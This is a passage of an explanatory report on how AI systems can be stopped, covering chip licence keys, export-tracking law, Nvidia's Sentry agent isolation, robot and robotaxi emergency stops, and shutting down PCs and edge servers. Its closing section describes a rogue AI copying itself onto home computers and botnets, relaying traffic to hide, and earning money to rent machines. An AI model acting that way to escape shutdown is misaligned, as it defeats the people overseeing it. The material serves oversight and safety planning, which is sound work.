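O'Gara and colleagues consider strong protection against tampering essential and list it among the problems that need more research. They also describe encrypted connections between accelerators, which could limit how many chips work together. Owners would still be able to use each chip for small jobs, but not to join thousands of them for a large training run.

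### Who holds the licence keys

Licensing gives someone other than a chip's owner the ability to stop it. Whoever controls the private key that signs the licences can do this, possibly from another country, without having to get past the guards and locked doors that restrict access to a button in a data hall. The owner can still stop the chip at any time by cutting the power.

Petrie leaves open who should authorise chips but recommends a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate to sign. The size of the quorum affects both security and power. Suppose five organisations each hold a key, and in any year each has a 1% chance of having its key stolen and a 1% chance of losing it, all independently.

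| Keys needed to sign | Yearly chance that thieves get enough keys | Yearly chance that too few keys remain | Holders who must refuse to stop the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.001% | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% | 1 |

Requiring signatures from three of the five key holders gives good protection against both theft and loss. It also means the chips stop only if at least three holders refuse to sign. If all five had to sign, any one of them could shut down every chip by doing nothing. Five governments might like that arrangement because each could stop the others, but a company that depended on the chips probably would not.

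Losing the keys would be worse for honest users than having them stolen. If nobody could sign licences, every chip that relied on those keys would eventually stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup gives thieves another target.

If someone stole the private key, the authoriser could not replace the matching public key in chips already in use, because that key is part of the circuit. The thief could keep signing licences for as long as those chips lasted. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches. If a million chips were divided evenly among ten keys, one stolen key would unlock 100,000 of them.

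The keyholders could not check every licence themselves. If a million chips each had 1,000 blocks, and each block needed two licences a day, they would have to sign about 23,000 licences a second. In practice, people would approve a list of owners and chips, and software would sign the licences. An intruder who altered the list could then obtain valid licences without stealing a key, so changes to the list need as much protection as the keys.

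The licence system also has to keep working when communications fail. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, although this would make a stop slower, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

### Nvidia's objection and China's complaint

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors (hidden ways to access or control a device) in the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The regulator claimed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature, and noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

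Some lawmakers did want a remote shutdown. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, had said that spring that he wanted to prevent chips from starting without a proper export licence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* described this as much harder than locating a chip.

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August, opposes any kill switch in chips. It argues that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure that hackers or a hostile state could use. NVIDIA's processors are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, so a successful attack could endanger people outside AI laboratories. The company also compares a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the parking brake of a customer's car.

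The Clipper chip of 1993 is a historical comparison for licensed AI accelerators. It was an encryption chip that let the US government recover the keys to users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users didn't trust it. The comparison is imperfect because a licensed accelerator would not let the authoriser read anyone's data, but both systems depend on central keys that would be very valuable to an attacker.

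Petrie's design answers part of the objection. It has no single circuit on the chip that an attacker could break to unlock it, and a licence check that the manufacturer discloses to buyers is not a secret backdoor. The keys remain a central weakness, and a quorum reduces that risk but does not remove it. The danger to hospitals also depends on which chips the rules cover. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023. Rules limited to those chips would leave nearly all other electronics alone, but could still affect hospitals that use services running in data centres.

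The argument about trust is harder to answer. A foreign buyer has good reason to avoid a chip that another government can switch off, and the H20 complaint shows that talk of such a switch can cause trouble for the seller. O'Gara and colleagues see a possible commercial benefit, because a US government that could deactivate smuggled chips might allow sales to countries it would otherwise cut off. They add that the government would need extremely high confidence in the technology before relaxing existing controls. A buyer who distrusts the American government might still choose a slower chip from elsewhere.

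### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect when exported AI chips have been diverted, but not a way to turn them off. The original bill, in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), would have required location checks within 180 days of becoming law. It also would have told the Commerce Department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could have included disabling them.

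The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). In June, Huizenga offered a version of it as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). This version no longer lists modifying chips among the methods to study. It gives the department a year to require a reliable way of checking whether a chip has been diverted, and its requirements cover only exported chips designed or marketed for AI data centres.

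Huizenga's text also states that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The clause doesn't clearly forbid the department from requiring such a mechanism, and another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers.

Companies could comply through inspections, signed declarations or automatic location checks. In an automatic check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,000 kilometres. The owner can make the chip look further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer, because that would require the signal to travel faster.

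The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He admits that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it.

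Nvidia has since moved towards tracking its chips. On 30 November 2026, it announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips a customer has and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors.

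Three days later, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed agreed to include it in the final defence package, according to people familiar with the negotiations cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it had passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

Foster wants a stronger law than the Chip Security Act, which could reveal that a chip has been smuggled but would not provide a way to stop it. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to check for a valid licence before they go online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Depending on the details, this could be the first American law to require something like Petrie's design.

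### Nvidia's Sentry

On 28 September 2026, Nvidia announced Sentry, security software that runs on separate hardware and can isolate an AI agent. It does not disable the accelerator that runs the model. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* calls Sentry a kill switch in its headline, but the article explains that it is not a universal off-switch for AI.

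According to NVIDIA (2026), the agent runs on an ordinary processor, and all its requests to the model pass through a BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles network traffic. Sentry runs on the BlueField-4 and checks the requests against the organisation's rules. It also examines the agent's memory from outside, so it doesn't depend on the agent to report its own behaviour. NVIDIA says Sentry can cut the agent off within milliseconds if it breaks a rule.

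This is similar to unplugging the agent's network cable, except that a program decides when to do it. Because the program runs on a separate processor, an agent that takes over its own machine can't simply turn Sentry off. But Sentry can enforce only the rules it has been given, and a flaw in its software could let a forbidden request through. The model also keeps running for other users.

Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that Sentry needs hardware that supports it and is part of a reference design, a plan companies can follow when building their own systems. It therefore protects organisations that choose to install it and keep it working. Someone running a model on stolen chips could leave it out.

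## Emergency stops on robots and driverless vehicles

Robots are the one kind of edge system that normally has a physical stop within reach of bystanders. A malfunctioning robot can crush someone's hand, and a person beside it has no time to call an operator or wait for a licence to expire. Driverless taxis also move among people, but bystanders have a harder time stopping them. On one of Waymo's models, the ordinary off button doesn't work while the car is driving itself.

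A robot's emergency stop acts on its actuators, the motors and other parts that move it, but may leave the computer on. If the AI model runs on board, it could therefore keep processing camera images and sending messages over the network while the robot stands still. To stop the computing as well, someone has to switch off the main supply or disconnect the battery.

### The rules for the red button

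*Safety of machinery* (2015), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) usually known as ISO 13850, sets out the principles for emergency stops on nearly all machines. It does not cover hand-held tools, or machines where a stop would not reduce the risk. A companion standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment.

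A single human action must be enough to trigger an emergency stop. The stop must work at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, without interfering with other protective functions, such as releasing a trapped person. ISO also requires that nobody should have to consider the consequences before pressing the button, so the designer must make the stop safe in any situation the machine might be in. A technician in a data hall can't assume the button there is safe to press, because it might cut off a hospital's records.

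An emergency stop button must be easy to see and quick to reach. It must be red, and any background behind it must be yellow. *What colour must an area stop pushbutton be?*, by the safety equipment maker Pilz, says ordinary stop buttons should preferably be black, grey or white, so that nobody confuses them with emergency stops. The sensor maker Leuze advises against labelling the emergency stop with text, because a visitor who can't read the local language should still recognise it.

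Each button should normally stop the whole machine. A designer may divide a production line into sections if stopping everything would create a hazard or disrupt work unnecessarily, but people must be able to tell which section each button controls. This is similar to dividing a data hall into zones, except that someone at a robot can usually see what they are stopping.

Once pressed, the button latches, staying down until somebody deliberately releases it. The previous edition of ISO's *Safety of machinery*, from 2006, also called for "direct opening", in which the force of the press pushes the electrical contacts apart even if they have stuck together. In the usual wiring, current flows through the closed contacts while the machine runs, so a cut wire also stops the machine.

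Releasing the button must not restart the machine; it only allows a separate start command. The 2006 edition allowed a reset only at the place where someone had pressed the button, which makes it less likely that a colleague across the hall will restart a robot while someone is still within its reach. The switch maker IDEC adds that the instruction manual must describe what to inspect before a reset.

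ISO does not accept an emergency stop as a substitute for guards and other protection. An arm moving at 2 metres per second travels a metre in the roughly half a second that an alert person needs to react.

### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three ways of stopping a machine by what happens to the power for its motors.

| Category | Power to the motors | Example | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
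|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | A slow conveyor belt | Yes |
| 1 | Stays on while the machine brakes, then goes off | A fast robot arm with a heavy load | Yes |
| 2 | Stays on after the machine has stopped | A robot arm that pauses while a worker loads a part | No |

The maker chooses between categories 0 and 1 after assessing the machine's risks. Category 2 is convenient for a short pause because the machine holds its position and can resume immediately. It is unsuitable for an emergency because a fault in the motor controls could set the machine moving again while someone's hand is in it.

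A category 0 stop is the simplest and does not use the controller that moves the machine. European Commission guidance allows a machine's mains disconnect switch to serve as its emergency stop if it is coloured red on yellow and meets the electrical requirements. A category 1 stop usually relies on the controller to slow the machine down, but the controller may be the part that has failed. Designers can deal with this by adding a timer in a separate safety circuit. If an arm normally stops within half a second, for example, the circuit could cut the power after one second, whatever the controller has done.

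Some parts may need power for longer than the rest of the machine. ISO's examples are braking devices and magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece by magnetism. If an electromagnet carrying a steel plate lost power at the same time as everything else, it would drop the plate.

### When cutting the power causes the harm

A humanoid robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls if its motors lose power. The top of a stiff 1.7-metre pole that tips over from rest hits the floor at √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) ≈ 7 metres per second. A robot with limp joints would fold up as it fell and probably land more slowly, but it could still badly injure a child standing next to it.

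The three categories don't suit a robot that has to balance. Category 0 makes it fall. Category 2 would let it stand still, but IEC 60204-1 doesn't allow that as an emergency stop. Category 1 works if the robot can first get into a position from which it can't fall, perhaps by kneeling. This takes a second or two, during which the robot can still hurt someone. If the fault is in the balance control itself, the robot may be unable to kneel, and letting it fall may do less harm than leaving its motors on.

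Vehicles have the same problem at higher speeds. Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres an hour, and brakes at a steady 3 metres per second squared. It takes 15 ÷ 3 = 5 seconds to stop and covers 15² ÷ (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres. At twice the speed, it would take 10 seconds and cover 150 metres. While braking, the car needs power for its sensors, steering and brake lights.

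If the same car lost all power and its brakes did not engage, it would coast for more than 500 metres, assuming air and tyre resistance slowed it by 0.2 metres per second squared. Brakes that clamp shut when the power fails would stop it much sooner, but a car with locked wheels can't steer around anyone.

### A standard for robots that can fall

IEEE (2025), an engineers' association, points out in its study of humanoid standards that most existing robot standards assume a machine is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the existing one for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't apply in industry.

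The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap for robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", according to *Robotics*, ISO's official page for the project. In June 2026, it was still a committee draft, an early version on which national bodies comment. Development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a member of the working group. If the group keeps to that timeline, the standard will appear around mid-2028.

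It will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It will not cover humanoid robots in homes, although people there are less likely than factory workers to know how to stop a robot or how far away to stand.

A lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, concerns this kind of stop. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had dismissed several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

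According to the law firm DDG's summary of the complaint, Gruendel had recommended in writing that Figure maintain a certified emergency-stop system. He also alleges that the company removed a safety feature for aesthetic reasons without its safety staff's approval, and stopped trying to get safety certification. He says the company gave a "change in direction" as its reason for dismissing him. VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired* reports that the complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot that cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door.

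These are one party's allegations, and they don't establish that any robot's emergency stop failed. They do show why certification matters to people who work near a robot, since they can't tell without testing whether its red button would still work after another part had broken.

### Wireless stops and lost signals

A button on a robot's body is hard to use if the robot is walking away or swinging its arms, so operators of mobile robots often carry a pendant, a hand-held control with its own emergency stop. Many pendants are wireless. A thick wall or a flat battery could keep a stop command from reaching the robot, so the robot must also stop if it loses contact with the pendant.

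IEC 60204-1 requires a machine under wireless control to stop automatically when it has received no valid signal for a set time, with a narrow exception for preprogrammed tasks that can safely continue out of range. A robot's wireless pendant, the operator's handheld controller, keeps sending a short message to confirm that the link works, and the robot stops if too many messages in a row fail to arrive. This is a dead man's switch in which the permission to run expires, usually after a second or less, unless a new message renews it.

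As with chip licences, shorter permissions make a robot stop sooner but also cause more needless stops. The table shows this for a hypothetical robot that moves at 1.5 metres per second and is sent ten messages a second, one in ten of which is lost at random.

| Time without a signal before the robot brakes | Distance covered in that time | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | 0.45 metres | About 780 a day |
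| 0.5 seconds | 0.75 metres | About 8 a day |
| 1 second | 1.5 metres | About one in 35 years |

The last figure is too optimistic because real radio links lose messages in bursts, for instance when the operator walks behind a metal cabinet. Users also have a motive to bypass the pendant if the robot stops for no reason several times a day.

A wireless pendant that is switched off or paired with a different robot still has a red button, and a frightened person may press it without stopping the robot. A button that lights up red only while connected reduces this danger.

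The rule about lost signals applies to the stop control. What a robot does when it loses its internet connection depends on where its AI model runs.

| Event | Robot with its model on board | Robot that depends on a remote model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone presses the emergency stop | The motors stop | The motors stop |
| The internet connection fails | The robot can carry on | The robot gets no new instructions |
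| The provider withdraws the model | Nothing changes | Every robot that uses the model loses its instructions |

A remote model makes a robot easier to stop from a distance, but an interrupted connection doesn't guarantee a safe stop. A badly designed robot might keep following its last instruction, such as "move forward". A sound design keeps balance, braking and the emergency stop on the robot itself, and uses the remote model for slower decisions, such as which box to fetch. If instructions stop coming, the robot's own controller can then put the box down and wait. Instructions can stop even when the network is working, as when Anthropic suspended two models within hours in June 2026.

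### What first responders can reach on a robotaxi

Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) tells police and firefighters how to deal with the company's driverless Jaguar I-PACE. The car has an ordinary start-stop button, gear selector and parking brake, but none of them works in autonomous mode. To use them, an emergency worker has to contact Waymo's staff, by phone or by pressing a button on the steering wheel, and ask them to authorise manual mode. The staff may ask for proof of identity first.

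A firefighter can keep the car from driving itself by opening any door and leaving it open. This is the quickest control that needs no authorisation. If the doors are locked, Waymo can unlock them remotely, but the guide tells responders to break a window if they need to get in immediately. They should also chock the wheels, because the car can roll even when it isn't driving.

| Person | What they can do |
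|---|---|
| Passer-by | Open a door, if it is unlocked |
| Police officer or firefighter | Break a window to open a door, call Waymo, or disconnect the car's batteries |
| Waymo's remote staff | Unlock the doors, confirm that the car will stay stopped, and authorise manual mode |

Disconnecting the batteries takes time and tools. The ordinary 12-volt battery is under the front hood, and responders have to cut two cables to disconnect it. The high-voltage battery has a disconnect under the rear seat. A second, isolated 12-volt battery in the rear supplies parts of the self-driving system, so some of that system's electronics may still have power after the car can no longer move.

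All these methods are for a car that has already stopped. Waymo designed the car to pull over for a police vehicle with flashing lights and to brake to a halt after a collision. A pedestrian in the car's path has to rely on the car's sensors and brakes.

Procedures differ between manufacturers. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* warns that the front touchscreen may not work after a serious incident because the car may have lost low-voltage power. A stop control available only on such a screen could therefore be unusable in an emergency.

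California's rules rely heavily on the remote operator. Since 1 July 2026, the state's Vehicle Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024), has required companies with driverless cars to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it. Each car also needs a two-way voice device so that someone beside it can reach the operator just as quickly. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 450 metres in 30 seconds, so the phone line can do little to prevent an imminent collision.

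If a car has an override system that lets someone at the scene move it, the company must give police and firefighters access to the system and train them to use it. The law doesn't require an emergency stop button on the outside of the car. Large commercial trucks are exempt from the voice device and override requirements.

Officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, for example around a fire. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars violate such an order, under regulations described in the agency's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

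California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to monitor the link to each driverless car, using a redundant communications network, and to describe what the car will do if the link fails or gets worse. This is more flexible than the rule for wireless pendants, which makes sense on a road. A car that braked wherever it lost its phone signal might stop in a tunnel or on a railway crossing, when it could have driven safely to the kerb.

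### San Francisco's power cut, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, some during rides, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

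Some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped during a power outage, although nobody had ordered them to. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also disrupted mobile networks.

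A simple model with invented numbers shows how such a backlog can stop most of a fleet. Suppose 500 cars are on the road and the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car asks once an hour, or about eight requests a minute in total. During an outage, each car asks after every five minutes of driving. If all 500 kept moving, they would send 100 requests a minute, two and a half times what the staff can answer. The fleet would settle at about 200 cars moving and 300 standing still, each waiting seven and a half minutes for an answer.

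A car that requests confirmation in effect needs permission to continue. Waiting is cautious for one car at one junction, but many cars waiting at once can block ambulances and one another. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford (Stanford CIS) noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street might require moving them in a particular order.

Waymo eventually paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Service resumed the following afternoon, according to *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (Friedman, 2025). The company has since said it will give its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. This should reduce the backlog, but the cars will also make more of these decisions without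 a human check.

The outage also revealed a weakness in relying on a remote operator to stop a car. A disaster that makes it urgent to stop or move the cars can also take down the phone network. Firefighters could still open a car's door without a signal, but they couldn't call the hotline.

### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will replace the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. Like the directive, it requires machines to have emergency stop devices that people can easily identify, see and reach, unless a stop would not reduce the risk. The device must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. Remote-controlled mobile machines must also stop automatically if they don't receive a confirming signal within a set time. For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation adds a supervisory function that lets a person stop the machine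 from a distance.

The EU's AI Act has a broader and less specific requirement. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. An abrupt power cut may not leave the system in a safe state. The button can be on a screen, and the article gives no rights to bystanders.

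The Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

An AI system in a robot is not automatically high-risk, so Article 14 may not apply to it. Whether or not it does, the Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop on most robots. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval laws, so neither the regulation nor Article 14 directly requires a robotaxi company to fit a stop button.

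### When a vandal presses the button

Designers accept that a vandal may press the button where an unwanted stop does less harm than a missed one. Suppose an unwanted stop on a factory robot costs €500 in lost production, and the button prevents one serious injury every 20 years. If the company values preventing that injury at €1 million, the button is worth €50,000 a year, which equals the cost of 100 unwanted stops. Few factories would have nearly that many, since they control who enters.

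The reset rules also limit the damage a vandal can do by pressing the button. Releasing it doesn't restart the robot, and staff can restart the robot after an inspection. A protective shroud, a raised collar around the button, stops a passing elbow or trolley from pressing it accidentally, but it must not obstruct someone who needs to stop the machine. Some buttons need a key to release them after a press. IDEC notes that ISO's 2015 edition no longer recommends these, though makers can still use them under certain conditions.

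An unwanted stop on a public road can hurt someone. A button on the outside of a robotaxi would let a robber trap its passengers at a red light, and a car that halted suddenly in fast traffic might cause a crash. Requiring people to phone in and pass identity checks to stop a car makes this misuse harder, but it also delays the stop when the caller is honest but is not a police officer or firefighter.

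Someone with a radio jammer could misuse a loss-of-signal stop from a distance, halting every warehouse robot that depends on a wireless pendant without having to get past a guard. A designer could make the robots ignore short interruptions, but a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would then travel another metre and a half for each second of delay. Where people work close to the robots, it is safer to have them stop at every loss of signal, even if jamming occasionally halts work for a shift.

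## Personal computers and unattended edge servers

Anyone at a desktop computer running an open-weight model can stop it by unplugging the computer, without needing a badge, a keyholder or a landlord's consent. But a regulator who wants to stop the same model has to find the computer first, and there may be thousands of others running it.

### The button, the plug and the battery

A short press of a PC's power button sends a request to the operating system instead of cutting the power directly. Under the UEFI Forum's *ACPI Hardware Specification*, an industry standard for power control in PCs, the request is to sleep or shut down, depending on the user's settings. Windows users can also set the button to turn off only the display, which would leave a model running. Malware that has taken over the operating system could ignore the request.

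Holding the power button down for four seconds makes the hardware force the machine off. *Event Input Signals and Their Usage* explains that on Intel's chipsets this doesn't depend on any response from the processor. These chipsets also cut the power immediately if the processor signals that it is overheating, because components that hot may no longer be able to take part in an orderly shutdown.

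Four seconds is the default delay, but a PC's firmware can set it to anything up to 14 seconds, so a button that has had no effect after five seconds may still work. On some machines, holding the button too long can restart the computer after it shuts down. Microsoft's *Force a shutdown and restart your Surface* tells owners of a frozen Surface to hold the button for about 20 seconds, until the computer shuts down and starts again.

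A forced power-off leaves the computer in soft-off, in which a small part of the circuitry stays powered so that the machine can restart. Unplugging a desktop removes that power too.

| Action | What happens to the model | What can start the computer again |
|---|---|---|
| Press the button briefly | Depends on the settings and the operating system | Another press, or an enabled wake-up signal |
| Hold the button down | Stops, usually after 4 seconds | Another press, or an enabled wake-up signal |
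| Unplug a desktop | Stops at once | Nothing, until someone restores the power |
| Unplug a running laptop | Continues on the battery | It is still on |

When power returns, some PCs start by themselves and others wait for someone to press the power button, according to Intel's *PCH and System Power States*. A PC that starts by itself will also restart the model if the owner has set it to load at startup. To keep the model off, someone has to leave the computer unplugged or change the startup setting before putting the computer back online.

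A laptop that has an 80 watt-hour battery and draws 80 watts while running a model can keep going for about an hour after someone unplugs the charger. Most modern laptops have the battery screwed inside the case, so holding down the power button is much quicker than removing the battery. A desktop connected to a small UPS also keeps running after the UPS is unplugged from the wall, so the person has to unplug the desktop from the UPS instead.

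### Turning a computer on from a distance

Some hardware can wake a PC without anyone touching it. Intel's chipsets accept a restart request from an expansion device, such as a network card, if the owner has enabled this. Companies use the feature to install updates at night.

Many business PCs also have out-of-band management, as servers do. Intel's version, Active Management Technology (AMT), lets administrators start a switched-off PC from a disk image supplied over the network, according to CodeProject's *Developing for Intel Active Management Technology*. An administrator could therefore force a PC off and restart it with a clean system that never loads the model. But an intruder with the administrator's password could turn the model back on just as easily.

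According to Intel, AMT needs a network connection and, if the computer is asleep or off, mains power. Someone at a laptop can therefore stop AMT from reaching it by switching it off and unplugging the charger. They can also keep a model running by unplugging the network cable before the administrator's command arrives.

The person at the machine can always stop it, and nobody else can be sure of doing so:

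- **An employer** can use AMT only on PCs that support it and remain connected.
- **An internet provider** can cut the line, but a local model doesn't need one.
- **An electricity company** can disconnect the house, along with the fridge and any medical equipment, and a laptop will keep going on its battery.
- **A software company** can send an update that blocks the model, but the owner can refuse it or stay offline.

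This arrangement works for accidents, such as an agent deleting someone's files, because the person most likely to notice is also close enough to unplug the computer. It doesn't help against deliberate misuse, because the only person who can reliably stop the model is the one who wants it to run.

### A server in a back room or a roadside cabinet

Often nobody near an edge server knows what it does, and the people who understand its software may be 300 kilometres away. A supermarket might analyse camera images on a server in a back room that cleaners, shop assistants and delivery drivers can enter. A city might control traffic lights with a server in a roadside cabinet that anyone could force open with a crowbar.

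Owners therefore protect these servers mainly against theft and tampering. They commonly use four measures:

- A **locked case** or cabinet keeps hands away from the disks and sockets.
- An **intrusion sensor** is a small switch that records when someone opens the cover and can send an alarm. Stricter versions erase the key to the disk.
- An **encrypted disk** makes the model weights and other data unreadable without a key.
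- **Measured boot** records a digital fingerprint of each piece of startup software before it runs. A security chip can then release the disk's key only if the fingerprints match the expected ones.

| Protection | Does it delay an emergency stop? | Does it delay an authorised restart? |
|---|---|---|
| Locked case | Yes, if the plug and button are inside | Only if someone has to open it |
| Intrusion sensor | No, but a strict version may erase the disk key when a helper opens the case | Yes, if it has erased the key |
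| Encrypted disk | No | Yes, if someone has to enter the key |
| Measured boot | No | Yes, if a repair has changed the startup software |

Only the lock delays the shutdown itself. The owner can avoid this delay by locking up the disks and sockets but leaving a covered power switch outside, labelled with a phone number. This adds little risk in a shop, since anyone in the back room could unplug the server anyway. On a street, any passer-by could use the switch to turn off the traffic lights, so a key switch that both the fire service and the road authority can operate is better. The key switch also has to disconnect any backup battery in the cabinet, or the server will keep running when the mains power is cut.

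Encryption makes it safer to cut a server's power, because the cut clears the disk key from working memory. But if the security chip releases the key automatically at startup, a thief who takes the whole server can turn it on and perhaps use the model through its normal interface.

The owner can prevent this by having the server fetch part of the key from head office each time it starts. After a shop assistant cuts the power, the server can't unlock its disk and restart until head office agrees. This is like a chip licence that the server needs only at startup, so a broken internet connection doesn't stop a running server. However, if a storm takes out both the power and the connection, the server can't restart until the connection is repaired, even if the power returns sooner.

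### An illustrative case: 400 shops

Suppose a retail chain has a server in each of its 400 shops and discovers at ten in the morning that the model on all of them is leaking customers' data. The company can stop the servers in three ways, and the figures for each are invented:

- Ten technicians can visit the shops. Each visit takes 90 minutes, including the drive.
- Ten people at head office can phone the shops. Each call takes six minutes, because the caller has to prove who they are and help somebody find the right plug.
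- One administrator can send power-off commands through the servers' management controllers to 50 shops at a time. Each group takes ten seconds, but 5% of the controllers don't respond.

| Method | Time until 380 servers are off | Time until all 400 are off |
|---|---|---|
| Visit every shop | 57 working hours | 60 working hours |
| Phone every shop | 3 hours 48 minutes | 4 hours |
| Remote commands, then visits to the other 20 | 80 seconds | About 3 hours |
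| Remote commands, then calls to the other 20 | 80 seconds | About 13 minutes |

Remote control is by far the fastest method, and it pays for itself even if there is never an emergency. If 400 servers each freeze once a year and a technician's visit costs €150, restarting them remotely saves €60,000 a year. CodeProject lists fewer technician visits as a main benefit of Intel's Active Management Technology (AMT).

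The example assumes that the controllers fail independently. If they all use the same network as the servers and an intruder has taken over that network, all 400 may fail to respond. Phone calls are a good backup because they don't depend on that network, though they work only while the shops are open. Outside those hours, the company needs technicians with keys, or a mobile connection to each controller.

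Remote control also helps a saboteur. Someone with a stolen administrator's password could shut down the servers in all 400 shops in 80 seconds, without breaking into any of them. They could also turn the servers back on after head office had stopped them. The company could limit each administrator to 20 servers an hour and require a second person's approval for more. A saboteur with one stolen password could then shut down only 5% of the servers in the first hour, while two administrators together could still stop all of them in minutes.

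A chain with several hundred servers can do all this because it knows where they are and owns the controllers. A public authority has neither advantage with other people's computers.

### Finding and stopping many local copies

A rogue AI system is fairly easy to switch off while it stays in data centres, but copies that have spread elsewhere are much harder to find. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, tracing many copies running on home computers or on a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) could be "effectively impossible".

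The paper suggests starting with the internet address a copy communicates from. The address could lead to a data centre or a household, but only the last computer's address would be visible if the copy relayed its messages through others, and there would be no address to trace if it stayed offline. Watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's output, might also help to recognise a system's writing, but they would not necessarily reveal where the copy is.

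A government can also make it harder for the system to spread. The paper proposes strict identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance work platforms, so that the system can't easily earn money and rent more machines. It also proposes searching for security flaws before the system can exploit them, and campaigns to persuade people not to cooperate with it. These measures don't stop copies that are already running.

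Slowing the spread of a system that copies itself matters because the faster it spreads, the larger the share of copies the authorities have to shut down. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of computers running the system doubles every week. The authorities would have to shut down more than half of the copies after each doubling to reduce the total.

| Share shut down each week | What happens to the number of copies |
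|---|---|
| 40% | Grows by 20% a week |
| 60% | Shrinks by 20% a week; fewer than one left after about 42 weeks |
| 90% | Shrinks by 80% a week; fewer than one left after about 6 weeks |

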